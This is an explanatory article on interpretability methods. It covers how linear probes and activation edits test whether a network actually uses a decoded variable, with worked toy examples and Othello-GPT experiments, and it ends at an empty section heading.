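# Testing by intervention whether a network uses a newly chosen linear variable

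## What an edit along a probe direction tests

A probe, a standard tool in interpretability research, is a small model that predicts some quantity from the numbers inside a larger network, such as the colour of a disc on a game board or whether a sentence is true. If a probe predicts well, those numbers contain information about the quantity, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the numbers so that the probe's prediction changes, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the output changes to match.

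### Transformers, activations and linear probes

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (word fragments, or moves in a game) and keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the sequence. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as

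$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has added its part. The running sum is the residual stream, and a final linear map turns it into a score for every possible next token. Anyone who wants to edit activations benefits from the addition: a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 4 is still in the sum at layer 8, unless some layer in between writes something that cancels it.

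A linear probe predicts a variable from a weighted sum of the entries of an activation $h$. For a yes/no variable, it predicts "yes" when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. Training picks the weight vector $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the predictions match the labels on a set of examples. The probe's score rises fastest in the direction of $w$, so this is the obvious direction to edit along. Researchers prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe might compute the variable from other information, and then its success would be little evidence about the network.

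The researcher chooses the target variable, so a failed linear probe rules out only one definition of it, and the researcher can define a related variable and train a new probe. In Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for a disc's colour reached only about 75% accuracy. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, and their probes exceeded 99%. For truth in language models, negation complicates the choice of variable. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, use a probe by Bürger and colleagues that separates whether a statement is true from whether it is affirmative or negated.

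Testing whether the network uses a variable matters more when the variable has been re-chosen, because someone who tries enough definitions will probably find one that a linear probe can recover. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that even linear maps are a powerful class when activations have many dimensions. One of these maps may well pick out a simple aspect of the world that the rest of the network never uses.

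### Decodable but not used

A variable is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations. It is causally used if changing its encoding changes the network's output in the way the variable implies. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) shows the difference with a network small enough to inspect by hand. The network adds three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and the output copies the second unit. A probe on the first unit decodes $i+j$ perfectly. To test whether the network uses this partial sum, we can run it on (1, 2, 3) and overwrite the first unit with 9, the value that unit takes on (4, 5, 6). If the network computed its output by adding $k$ to the partial sum, the output would change to 9 + 3 = 12. The output stays at 6 because it depends only on the second unit.

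Trained networks can also encode properties they don't use. In the controlled synthetic tests of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes extracted properties with high accuracy even when the task didn't require them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, yet replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. A probe's accuracy can therefore understate or overstate a variable's role in the prediction.

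In a recent study, Tiwari and colleagues instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder (a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, or "features") to break down what a truth probe was reading. They ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's weight vector, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, more than the 0.61 expected by chance, but most of the features the probe weighted heavily were not the ones the answer depended on most.

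They then deleted features and counted how many answers changed. On held-out statements, deleting features that were on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of features that only the probe ranked highly and 1.0% for random features. The gap between the first two was wider in their main run (13% against 6%), so its size is uncertain. The probe-only features clearly affect some answers, but a large weight in a probe still looks like weak evidence that a feature plays a large role in the computation.

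### The test in steps

An edit is informative only if the variable matters to the task. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) requires a task that nobody could solve without the variable and a network that solves it well.

1. Run the network on an ordinary input and check that the probe reads the correct value, $v$.
2. Choose a counterfactual value $v'$ and work out what output it implies. The answer has to come from the rules of the task, independently of the network.
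3. Edit the activation so that the probe reads $v'$.
4. Let the later layers run on the edited activation, with the network's weights unchanged.
5. Compare the output with the one that $v'$ implies.
6. Score the unedited output against that same answer. This is the null edit baseline.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) established this kind of test with Othello-GPT. They took a board $B$, chose a board $B'$ that differed from it in one square, and edited the activations until the probe's output matched $B'$. They then took the network's top $N$ predictions, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on $B'$, and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The null edit baseline matters because flipping one disc leaves many legal moves legal, so a network unaffected by the edit would still get many predictions right. When Nanda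 and colleagues ran the test on their own variable, the baseline was 2.72 errors per case, and the edit reduced this to 0.10.

In step 3, attention in the later layers still reads from earlier positions in the sequence, which the edit did not change, and can write the old board back into the activation. Li and colleagues therefore edited the last position at a chosen layer and at every layer after it.

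It may not be obvious why any of this reveals more than a better probe would. On ordinary inputs, a good probe and a good network agree automatically. If the probe always reports the right board and the network always predicts the legal moves, then the output always matches what the probe's reading implies, whether or not either depends on the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg put the condition as an equation. Let $g$ be the probe, $f_2$ the part of the network that runs from the activation to the output, and $\varphi$ the rule that takes the variable to the output it implies. Leaving aside aspects of the output that the variable says nothing about, the variable is causal if

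$$f_2(z) = \varphi(g(z)),$$

and they suggest checking this at activations $z$ that no input produces. An edit makes such a check possible, because it separates the probe's reading from everything that normally varies along with it. The same fact is the method's main weakness. The edited activation may be off-distribution, meaning that no ordinary input would produce it, and the network's behaviour there may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

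### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds a multiple of the weight vector to the activation:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha w.$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Since $w \cdot \tilde{h} = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$, moving the probe's score from $s$ to $s'$ requires $\alpha = (s' - s)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. A common alternative to using the probe's weights as the direction is the difference-in-means direction, which is the mean activation over examples of one class minus the mean over examples of the other.

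Li and colleagues had only a nonlinear probe that worked, and a nonlinear probe has no single weight vector. They followed its gradient instead:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h), v')}{\partial h}.$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that shrinks as the prediction approaches $v'$. They repeated the step several times. The procedure is like probe training, except that it updates the activation and keeps the probe's weights fixed. For a linear yes/no probe that outputs a probability $p$, with $v'$ equal to 0 or 1 and the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient is $(p - v')w$. Each step therefore again adds a multiple of $w$, which gets smaller as $p$ nears $v'$. With a nonlinear probe, the direction also depends on $h$.

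Removal subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

After removal, $w \cdot \tilde{h} = 0$ for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish between inputs. Barez and colleagues trace the use of removal as a test of probes to "amnesic probing", which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. Removal does not replace the old value with a new one, so it lets us predict only that the output will be damaged. *Refit the Probe* (2026) also found that a newly trained probe could still recover the variable after removal.

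An interchange edit borrows the new value from a second input. Run the network on that input, record the activation $h_s$, and give $h$ the same component along $w$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{w \cdot h_s - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

This leaves no edit strength to tune, and the network does produce the new component, although combining it with the rest of $h$ may still give an off-distribution activation.

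Overwriting a hidden unit with 9 in the adding network was an interchange edit on a whole unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to directions by rotating the activation, swapping a coordinate, and rotating back. The paper illustrates this with a small network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. The network rotates the input by 20° to get two hidden units and outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8.

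On input (0, 1) the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and on (1, 1) they are 0.60 and 1.28. Copying only the first unit from (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The answer stays "false", although setting $x_1$ to 1 should make it "true". The rotation puts $x_1$ along the direction (0.94, 0.34). Replacing the component along that direction with its value from (1, 1) changes the units to 0.60 and 1.28, so the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true". The network therefore had a usable encoding of $x_1$ that the single-unit test missed.

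### A network with two copies of one variable

A test on a single direction can also miss a variable that the network uses. Suppose an activation has two entries, $(a, b)$, which both equal the same variable $z$ before any edit, and the output is $a$. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ reads $b$, so it decodes $z$ without error. An edit along that direction turns $(z, z)$ into $(z, z+\alpha)$, which moves the probe's reading by $\alpha$ but doesn't change the output for any $\alpha$. An edit along $(1, 0)$ gives $(z+\alpha, z)$, so the output moves by $\alpha$ while the original probe still reads $z$.

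| Edit | Along (0, 1) | Along (1, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add with strength $\alpha$ | $(z, z+\alpha)$, output $z$ | $(z+\alpha, z)$, output $z+\alpha$ |
| Follow the gradient of a probe with these weights | only $b$ moves, output $z$ | only $a$ moves, output moves with it |
| Remove | $(z, 0)$, output $z$ | $(0, z)$, output 0 |
| Interchange with an input where $z = z_s$ | $(z, z_s)$, output $z$ | $(z_s, z)$, output $z_s$ |

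Decoding accuracy gives no hint of which direction to prefer. Any weights $(w_1, w_2)$ that sum to 1 decode $z$ perfectly, since $w_1 z + w_2 z = z$. Give each of these probes exactly the strength that moves its own reading from $z$ to $z'$, and the output moves by

$$\frac{w_1}{w_1^2 + w_2^2}\,(z' - z).$$

The edit produces none of the intended change for the probe (0, 1), all of it for (1, 0) and (½, ½), and 40% of it for (2, −1), even though all four probes predict the variable perfectly.

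A failed edit therefore gives only indirect evidence about whether the network uses a variable, because it tests a single direction. In this network $z$ completely controls the output, but someone who edited only along (0, 1) would report that the network ignores $z$.

The example is artificial, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the same structure in general terms, with a variable in one part of the activation and later computation that depends only on another part. Duplicated variables also turn up in practice. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) took an agent's hidden state $Z$, split it into halves $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and estimated how much information about obstacles, $S$, the halves shared:

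$$R = I(S, Z_1) + I(S, Z_2) - I(S, Z).$$

The result was 0.6 nats, compared with the 0.69 that the two-copy network would give if $z$ were equally often 0 and 1. The estimate is rough, because the paper approximates each of the three terms by training a network to maximize a lower bound, but it suggests duplication.

Both edits in the toy case also make $a$ and $b$ unequal, which never happens with ordinary inputs. This is harmless here because the output doesn't depend on $b$. If the output were the average of the two copies, editing only one would produce half the expected change. If a later layer compared the copies, the edit could have a completely different effect.

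### What a successful edit supports

Suppose the edit changes the output as $v'$ implies. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that interpretability papers often describe correlational evidence in causal language, and it also cautions against claiming too much from interventions. In its example, an edit that changes whether a model refuses a request is not enough to show that it has found *the* refusal mechanism. It helps to distinguish three claims: that the direction can drive the output, that the network normally relies on it, and that the researcher has named the variable correctly.

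A successful edit is direct evidence that the direction can drive the output, provided that other directions of the same length do worse. Sometimes they do as well or better. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested "function vectors", directions that researchers extract from examples of a task and add in order to make a model perform it. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.82, and four comparison directions ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.54, while three vectors that should have had less effect scored between 0.61 and 0.67. A random direction scored only 0.18, so someone who used only random directions as controls would have concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the right vector.

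Even a clean result does not single out one direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour, because an edit can include any amount of a component that the output is insensitive to. In the two-copy network, for example, edits along (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −3) have the same effect on the output.

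Adding a large vector along a direction is poor evidence for the stronger claim that the network normally relies on that direction. The function vectors that worked in Llama and Qwen were much larger than the models' natural changes in activation. When the experimenters kept the task but remapped its output labels, the unedited models followed the new mapping, but the effect of the added vector did not. The vector was therefore probably not recreating the state that the models reach by themselves. Interchange edits are better evidence because their values come from real inputs, though they can also work by a route that the network does not normally use. Removing the direction tests reliance most directly, since a network that relies on it should perform worse without it. But as Barez and colleagues note, unchanged performance does not prove that the information was unused, because the network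 may have used another copy after the removal.

Even when an edit changes the output as predicted, the researcher may have misnamed the variable, because different variables can imply the same change in every case tried. Tiwari and colleagues deleted the features that the probe and the model shared, which changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", without making the answers more accurate. At least under that instruction, the features pushed the model towards the word "True", so labelling them "honesty" would have been wrong.

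Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They then used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by optimizing the effect of interchange edits, to find an encoding of the relation "this word entails that one". Every interchange gave the output that the relation predicted, but the encoding could be split into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The network was therefore storing the pair of words, not the relation between them. They ran the same analysis on a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. There the encoding of "these two match" did not split into encodings of the two objects, which supports the claim that the network stored the relation itself.

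## Flipping discs in Othello-GPT

The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on any board, including one an experimenter makes up. An experimenter who edits a disc's colour in Othello-GPT's activations can therefore work out beforehand which moves the network should predict if it uses the edited colour. Most language model tasks don't have such a definite answer.

### The game and the network

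Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. The four centre squares start with two discs of each colour, and Black moves first. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* requires every move to outflank at least one opposing disc. A move outflanks an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal row of opposing discs when the new disc is at one end and another disc of the mover's colour is at the other. All outflanked discs flip to the mover's colour. A player with no legal move forfeits the turn.

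Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves, such as "C4, C3". The list doesn't mention colours or captures, so finding out who owns a disc late in the game means replaying every capture that affected its square. One move can flip discs in several directions, including discs far from the one just placed.

The network has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and its activations have 512 entries. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, and nothing in the input indicates which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The random-games version's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Most of what follows concerns the random-games version.

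To test whether the network had memorized the games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on games it had not been trained on was still only 0.02%. This rules out memorized move lists, but different move orders can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards could still have appeared in training.

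### Probes for black and white, then for mine and yours

Li and colleagues first trained probes to label every square black, white or empty. A probe that always answers "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares. The linear probes were wrong on more than 20% at every layer, only slightly better than linear probes on an untrained network, which were wrong on 27–29%. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer between the activation and the answer, were wrong on 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network, nonlinear probes were wrong on about 26%, so they could not have been computing the board by themselves from a bare record of the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's encoding of the board was essentially nonlinear.

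That conclusion was overturned within a few months. According to Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024), Neel Nanda published the finding that linear probes were enough, with a few example edits, in March 2023. The paper by Nanda and colleagues followed later that year with a systematic test. With the labels MINE, YOURS and EMPTY, their linear probes' accuracy rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer they probed to 99.6% near the output. This was slightly better than the 98.7% that nonlinear probes for black and white reached in the same comparison.

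A little algebra shows why the old labels defeat a linear probe if the network stores the new ones. Let $m$ be +1 for a disc of mine and −1 for a disc of yours, and let $t$ be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. With +1 standing for black, the disc's colour is

$$c = m\,t.$$

A disc's colour is the product of $m$ and $t$, and no weighted sum of the two equals that product. If a black disc is never captured, its value of $m$ alternates between +1 and −1 as the turn passes back and forth, so a probe that reads colour along the direction of $m$ gives opposite answers equally often. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining $m$ with $t$.

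The linear probes' accuracy fits this explanation. A probe that recognizes every empty square and guesses the colour of every disc would be right on about 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares. Linear probes for black and white reached 75% in one paper and just under 80% in the other.

Nanda and colleagues labelled black discs as MINE on odd-numbered moves and white discs as MINE on even-numbered ones, but a forfeited turn breaks this alternation. Baldwin avoided this small problem by checking whose turn it was on each board.

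### The gradient edit and the linear edit

Both edits change the state of one square, for example D4 from YOURS to MINE, and leave the list of moves alone. The gradient edit of Li and colleagues works through the nonlinear probes, one layer at a time:

1. Run the network on the move list up to the end of layer 4.
2. Take several gradient steps on the activation at the last position, so that the probe for that layer reads the new state of the square.
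3. Run the next layer on the edited activation.
4. Continue in this way until the edit at layer 8, then let the final linear map turn the result into a score for each move.

A single edit tends to wear off. In one plotted example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at layer 5, but the probe at layer 6 showed the old colour again, presumably because attention had restored the old board. The new colour persisted when they also made edits at later layers.

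To make the linear edit, Nanda and colleagues added $\alpha w$ once at each layer, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector for the new state of the square. They added the square's MINE direction to flip a disc from YOURS to MINE, and its EMPTY direction to erase a disc.

The vector for "D4 is MINE" at a given layer is the same in every game, whereas the direction of the gradient edit varies. MINE and YOURS are relative to the player to move, so turning a black disc white requires the MINE vector when White is to move and the YOURS vector when Black is.

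### Scoring an edit on a board with five discs

The opening of the federation's sample game is small enough to score by hand. Black first plays C4, which flips the white disc on D4. The board now has black discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5 and a white disc on E5. White is to move, so the white disc is MINE and the black discs are YOURS.

On the diagonal through C3, D4 and E5, C3 is empty, D4 is YOURS and E5 is MINE, so White can play C3 and outflank the disc on D4. If an edit flips D4 to MINE, White has nothing left to outflank on this diagonal. C3 then becomes illegal, because no other line supports the move. The only opposing disc still next to C3 is on C4, and the square behind it is empty.

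| | C3 | D4 | E5 | Legal moves for White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | empty | YOURS | MINE | C3, C5, E3 |
| After the edit | empty | MINE | MINE | B4, C5, D6, E3, F4 |

The flip also makes three new moves legal, because the white disc on D4 can serve as the far end of a row. White can now play B4 to outflank C4, F4 to outflank E4, or D6 to outflank D5.

The altered board has five legal moves, so the score compares the network's top five predictions with the five moves in the second row. Since both sets have the same size, every illegal prediction (a false positive) leaves out one legal move (a false negative).

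A network that ignores the edit would give almost all of its probability to C3, C5 and E3, so two squares with negligible probability would fill the rest of the top five. If neither of these two squares is B4, D6 or F4, there are six errors, three false positives (C3 and the two squares) and three false negatives (B4, D6 and F4). If both are legal on the altered board, there are only two errors.

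The six errors outnumber the four squares whose legality changed. Similarly, in the benchmark of Li and colleagues, the null edit baseline was 2.68 errors, while an edit changed the legality of 2.12 squares on average.

A network unaffected by the edit can also get a perfect score by luck. If the edit erases D4 instead of flipping it, only C5 and E3 are legal, and the score counts errors in the network's top two predictions. The unedited network gives C3, C5 and E3 roughly equal probability, so about one time in three its top two will be C5 and E3, with no errors. A single success is therefore weak evidence, and both papers averaged over 1,000 cases.

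### How well the edits worked

Li and colleagues tested the gradient edit on 1,000 cases in which legal play could produce the altered board and on another 1,000 in which it could not. Nanda and colleagues compared both edits on flips and then on erasures, which the earlier paper had not tried. The numbers are average errors per case.

| Test | Null edit | Gradient edit | Linear edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
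| Flip, reachable boards (2022) | 2.68 | 0.12 | not run |
| Flip, unreachable boards (2022) | 2.59 | 0.06 | not run |
| Flip (2023) | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase (2023) | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Errors come in pairs, so an average of 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 cases means about 60 wrongly predicted moves in total. The predictions therefore matched the altered board perfectly in at least 94% of cases. For linear erasures, the figure is about 99%.

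The two edits are practically tied on flips. The gap of 0.02 errors amounts to ten wrong moves in 1,000 cases, too few to say the linear edit is better. Its advantage is larger on erasures, where it makes about 45 fewer wrong moves.

When a player places a disc on a square, attention heads in the first layer add a vector at later positions that records the move. Nanda and colleagues calculated this vector from the network's weights and found that its average cosine similarity with the EMPTY direction for the same square was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Adding the EMPTY direction therefore roughly cancels the record of the move, which may help explain why erasing works so well.

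These results are strong evidence that the edited directions can control the output, even though the null edit is generally a weak control because a large push in any direction might change the predictions. To score near zero here, an edit has to produce one particular set of moves, which depends on the square, its new state and the rest of the board. A push that only disrupted the network would almost never do this.

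The edits don't seem to write the new moves straight into the output, even though both continue into the last layers. When Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the probe read the new board, but the predicted moves still fitted the old one. The layers between the first edit and the output evidently have to turn the altered board into moves.

The score depends only on which moves rank highest, so an edit could score well even if it barely lifts the new legal moves above the rest. Baldwin points out this weakness in Nanda's first examples, where the newly legal moves got much lower probabilities than the moves that had been legal all along. Li and colleagues also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from an even spread over the altered board's legal moves, and the results followed the same pattern as the error counts.

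Later papers have repeated the linear edit, including *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) and *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which used newly trained networks.

### Boards that no game can reach

The altered five-disc board above could never occur in a real game. Black's first move always flips exactly one disc, so a five-disc board must have four black discs and one white, not three and two. Kenneth Li, the first author of the 2022 paper, gives another example in The Gradient's *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* It is a board with two separate blocks of discs, which legal play cannot produce because every move has to land next to an existing disc.

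Boards that no game can produce make it harder to explain the results by memorization, because a stored table of boards from the training games, each with its legal moves, would have no entry for them. If an edit instead changed the activation to one that stands for another board in the table, the network could look up the legal moves without using individual discs. The experiment without C5 openings doesn't exclude this, because the same boards can arise from other openings.

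The gradient edit did at least as well on unreachable boards, with 0.06 errors against 0.12 on reachable ones. No sequence of legal moves leads to an unreachable board, so the edited activations were almost certainly off-distribution, but the later layers still produced the moves that the rules imply. Li compares the test to Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting pieces so that players can't rely on memorized openings.

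A network that had memorized which lines of squares allow a capture could still predict legal moves correctly on unreachable boards. Whether a move is legal depends on single lines, and an unreachable board can consist entirely of lines that appeared many times in training. Such a network would need the state of each disc, however, and the edit tests whether the network uses those states. Correct predictions on unreachable boards are good evidence against a lookup table of whole positions, but weaker evidence about how the network stores the rule for a single line.

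### When an edit changes a second disc

An edit is supposed to change one square and leave the other 63 alone, but a single activation encodes all of them. Suppose that $w_A$ is the probe direction for one square and $w_B$ the direction for another. Adding $\alpha w_A$ to the activation changes the second probe's score by

$$\alpha\, w_B \cdot w_A.$$

This is zero only if the two directions are at right angles.

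Baldwin trained his own Othello network and made an edit to flip the disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have changed the legal moves. According to the probe, the edit also flipped B2. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was still legal on the board Baldwin intended. Its predictions were correct for the board that the probe now read, not for the intended one.

The error count doesn't distinguish this kind of failure from a failure to use the board. In both cases the predictions don't match the intended board, but in Baldwin's example they support the view that the network uses the encoded discs. To tell which failure occurred, an experimenter has to read all 64 squares after the edit, not just the one they meant to change.

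It isn't clear where the overlap comes from. The network may encode A1 and B2 along overlapping directions. Alternatively, the network's directions may not overlap, and the probe for A1 may have picked up part of the direction for B2. The two discs often have the same owner, so B2 helps to predict A1, and because the probe is trained only for accuracy, training favors using this correlation.

Li and colleagues tried to prevent side effects by penalizing the gradient edit whenever it moved the probe's reading of another square away from its original state. The penalty didn't clearly help. In runs that started at layer 5, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 with it, with no obvious relation to the penalty's weight. Evidently, either the side effects of single flips were too rare to affect the average much, or the penalty did as much harm as good.

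### Latent saliency maps

Once an edit works reliably, it can also help to explain individual predictions. Li and colleagues used theirs to draw what they call latent saliency maps, which show how much each disc contributes to a predicted move. Pick a move and record its probability $p_0$. Then flip one disc $s$ in the activations, run the rest of the network, and record the new probability $p_s$. The saliency of that disc is

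$$S_s = p_0 - p_s.$$

Repeating the flip for every disc and colouring the board by the results produces a saliency map. It assigns importance to discs on a board that the network never receives, rather than to the moves in the input list, as an ordinary saliency map would.

For the network trained on random games, the maps mostly highlight the discs that make the move legal: the opposing disc next to the new one, and the disc of the mover's colour at the far end of the row. When a move would capture several discs in a row, only the nearest of them stands out. This follows from the rules. In the row empty, YOURS, YOURS, MINE, flipping the second YOURS still leaves one disc to capture, but flipping the first puts one of the mover's own discs next to the empty square, so no capture is possible.

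The maps can also miss discs that matter. If a move captures along two lines, either line is enough to make it legal, so flipping a disc in one of them hardly changes the prediction. Both lines may look unimportant, although the move would be illegal if neither line captured. Li and colleagues discuss this limitation and leave it for future work. Flipping discs in both lines together would show that the move depends on them, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

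A disc can also get a positive saliency when it plays no part in the capture. On the five-disc board, a perfect network that spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves would give C3 a probability of 1/3. Flipping D4 makes C3 illegal, so D4 gets a saliency of 1/3. Flipping C4 leaves C3 legal but raises the number of legal moves from three to five, which lowers the probability of C3 to 1/5 and gives C4 a saliency of about 0.13. Li and colleagues subtract the board's average from every value before plotting, which removes only the part of this effect that all discs share.

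In the maps for the championship network, many discs that don't affect whether the move is legal also have high saliency. Li and colleagues attribute this to strategy, since expert players consider the whole board when choosing moves. That is plausible, but less accurate probes could also spread saliency across the board, because edits made through them may change more than the intended disc. The best nonlinear probe for this network erred on 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games.

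## Layers, game stages and model sizes where the Othello edit fails

The successful Othello edits changed several layers in the same run, so they don't show which layers use the board state. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. Editing the middle layers changed the predicted moves, but editing either of the last two had no visible effect, even though probes decoded the board state most accurately near the end of the network.

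### Editing one layer through an inverted probe

Hazineh and colleagues' probe $L$ turns an activation $z$ with 512 entries into 192 scores, three for each of the 64 squares. They trained a second linear map to invert the probe, so that the scores $s'$ of an altered board yield an activation $z'$ with

$$L(z') = s'.$$

Many activations satisfy this equation, since 192 conditions don't determine 512 numbers. The equation doesn't distinguish the activation that the network would produce on the altered board from the others.

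To know what output a successful edit should produce, the researchers took an unfinished game and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on the game with move B added, edited one layer to encode the board after move A instead, and compared the output with the network's output when the game really includes move A. This edit usually changes several squares, because each move places a disc and flips others.

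The comparison used logits, the scores that the network computes for each move before converting them to probabilities. For two lists of logits $u$ and $v$, the cosine similarity is

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

They averaged this over 50 games for each layer and game length, and subtracted the similarity without an edit.

This measure is flawed because adding the same constant to every logit changes the cosine similarity but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (0, 2) have a similarity of 0. Adding 10 to every logit gives (12, 10) and (10, 12), which have the same probabilities as before but a similarity of 0.98. Comparisons between layers at one game length are fairly reliable because they share the same unedited similarity, but comparisons between early and late games are less reliable because an edit has little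 room to improve a similarity that is already high.

### The best layers for an edit

Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a similar pattern across layers in a newly trained eight-layer network. They flipped one disc after 20 moves and scored only the squares whose legality the flip changes. If $d_{\text{old}}$ and $d_{\text{new}}$ are the distances from the network's prediction to the correct answers for the original and altered boards, then

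$$\text{Edit Index} = \frac{d_{\text{old}} - d_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}} + d_{\text{new}}}.$$

The index is −1 when the prediction fits the original board and +1 when it fits the altered one. A second score, Edit Fidelity, covers the whole output. It is 1 when the output perfectly matches the altered board, 0 when the match is no better than the unedited prediction's, and negative when the edit makes the match worse.

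The results below come from their "inverse map", a small nonlinear network that takes a board and produces an activation to replace the one at the last position. The probe accuracies come from Hazineh and colleagues' network.

| Layer | Probe accuracy (Hazineh and colleagues) | Edit Index (Brodjian and colleagues) | Edit Fidelity (Brodjian and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90.8% | −0.20 | −0.99 |
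| 2 | 94.8% | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 97.1% | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 98.3% | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 99.1% | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 99.5% | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 99.5% | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 99.5% | +0.16 | −2.08 |

The edit improves the output only at layers 4 and 5. The best probe is at a different layer, so choosing the layer by probe performance would have led to a failed edit.

### Why edits fail in the last layers

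The failure at layer 8 is the easiest to explain, because only a normalization step and the final linear map come after that layer. Adding a vector there changes the logits by essentially the same amounts in every game. But the effect of flipping a disc on the legal moves depends on the rest of the board, so an edit at layer 8 couldn't have produced the right moves even if the network used the board in earlier layers.

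Some computation remains after layers 6 and 7, but Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the network finishes computing the board state in the middle layers and has already read it by the time it reaches these layers. They base this partly on attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which would help to work out who owns each disc. In a sample game, these made up about 87% of the heads in layers 5 and 6 but only 22% in layer 7.

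Brodjian and colleagues tested the idea more directly by preventing each position from attending to any other from a given layer onwards. This raised the network's prediction loss by only 0.013 nats when it started at layer 7, by 0.076 when it started at layer 6, and by more than 0.258 when it started at layer 5 or earlier. The last two layers therefore rely almost entirely on the activation at the last position, which makes it unlikely that edits at layer 6 or 7 fail because later layers read the old board from unedited positions.

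A poor inverse map is a more serious possibility. When Brodjian and colleagues gave their map the *unedited* board, which should have changed nothing, the output stayed accurate only at layers 4 and 5. In later layers, overwriting the activation evidently destroys other information that the network needs. But their linear edit, which makes only the smallest change needed to move the probe's reading, also failed from layer 6 onwards. The most likely explanation is that the network has already used the board by then, and the board remains decodable because its encoding stays in the residual stream.

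Chawla and colleagues found a similar gap for another variable in a network trained on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a capture flips only the two outermost discs of a row. Probes in layers 5 to 8 estimated the probability that a move list came from each game to within about 10 percentage points on average. Adding the direction for the variant at layer 5 made the network favour the variant's rules, but adding it at layers 6 to 8 had little effect.

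### Why edits fail in the early layers

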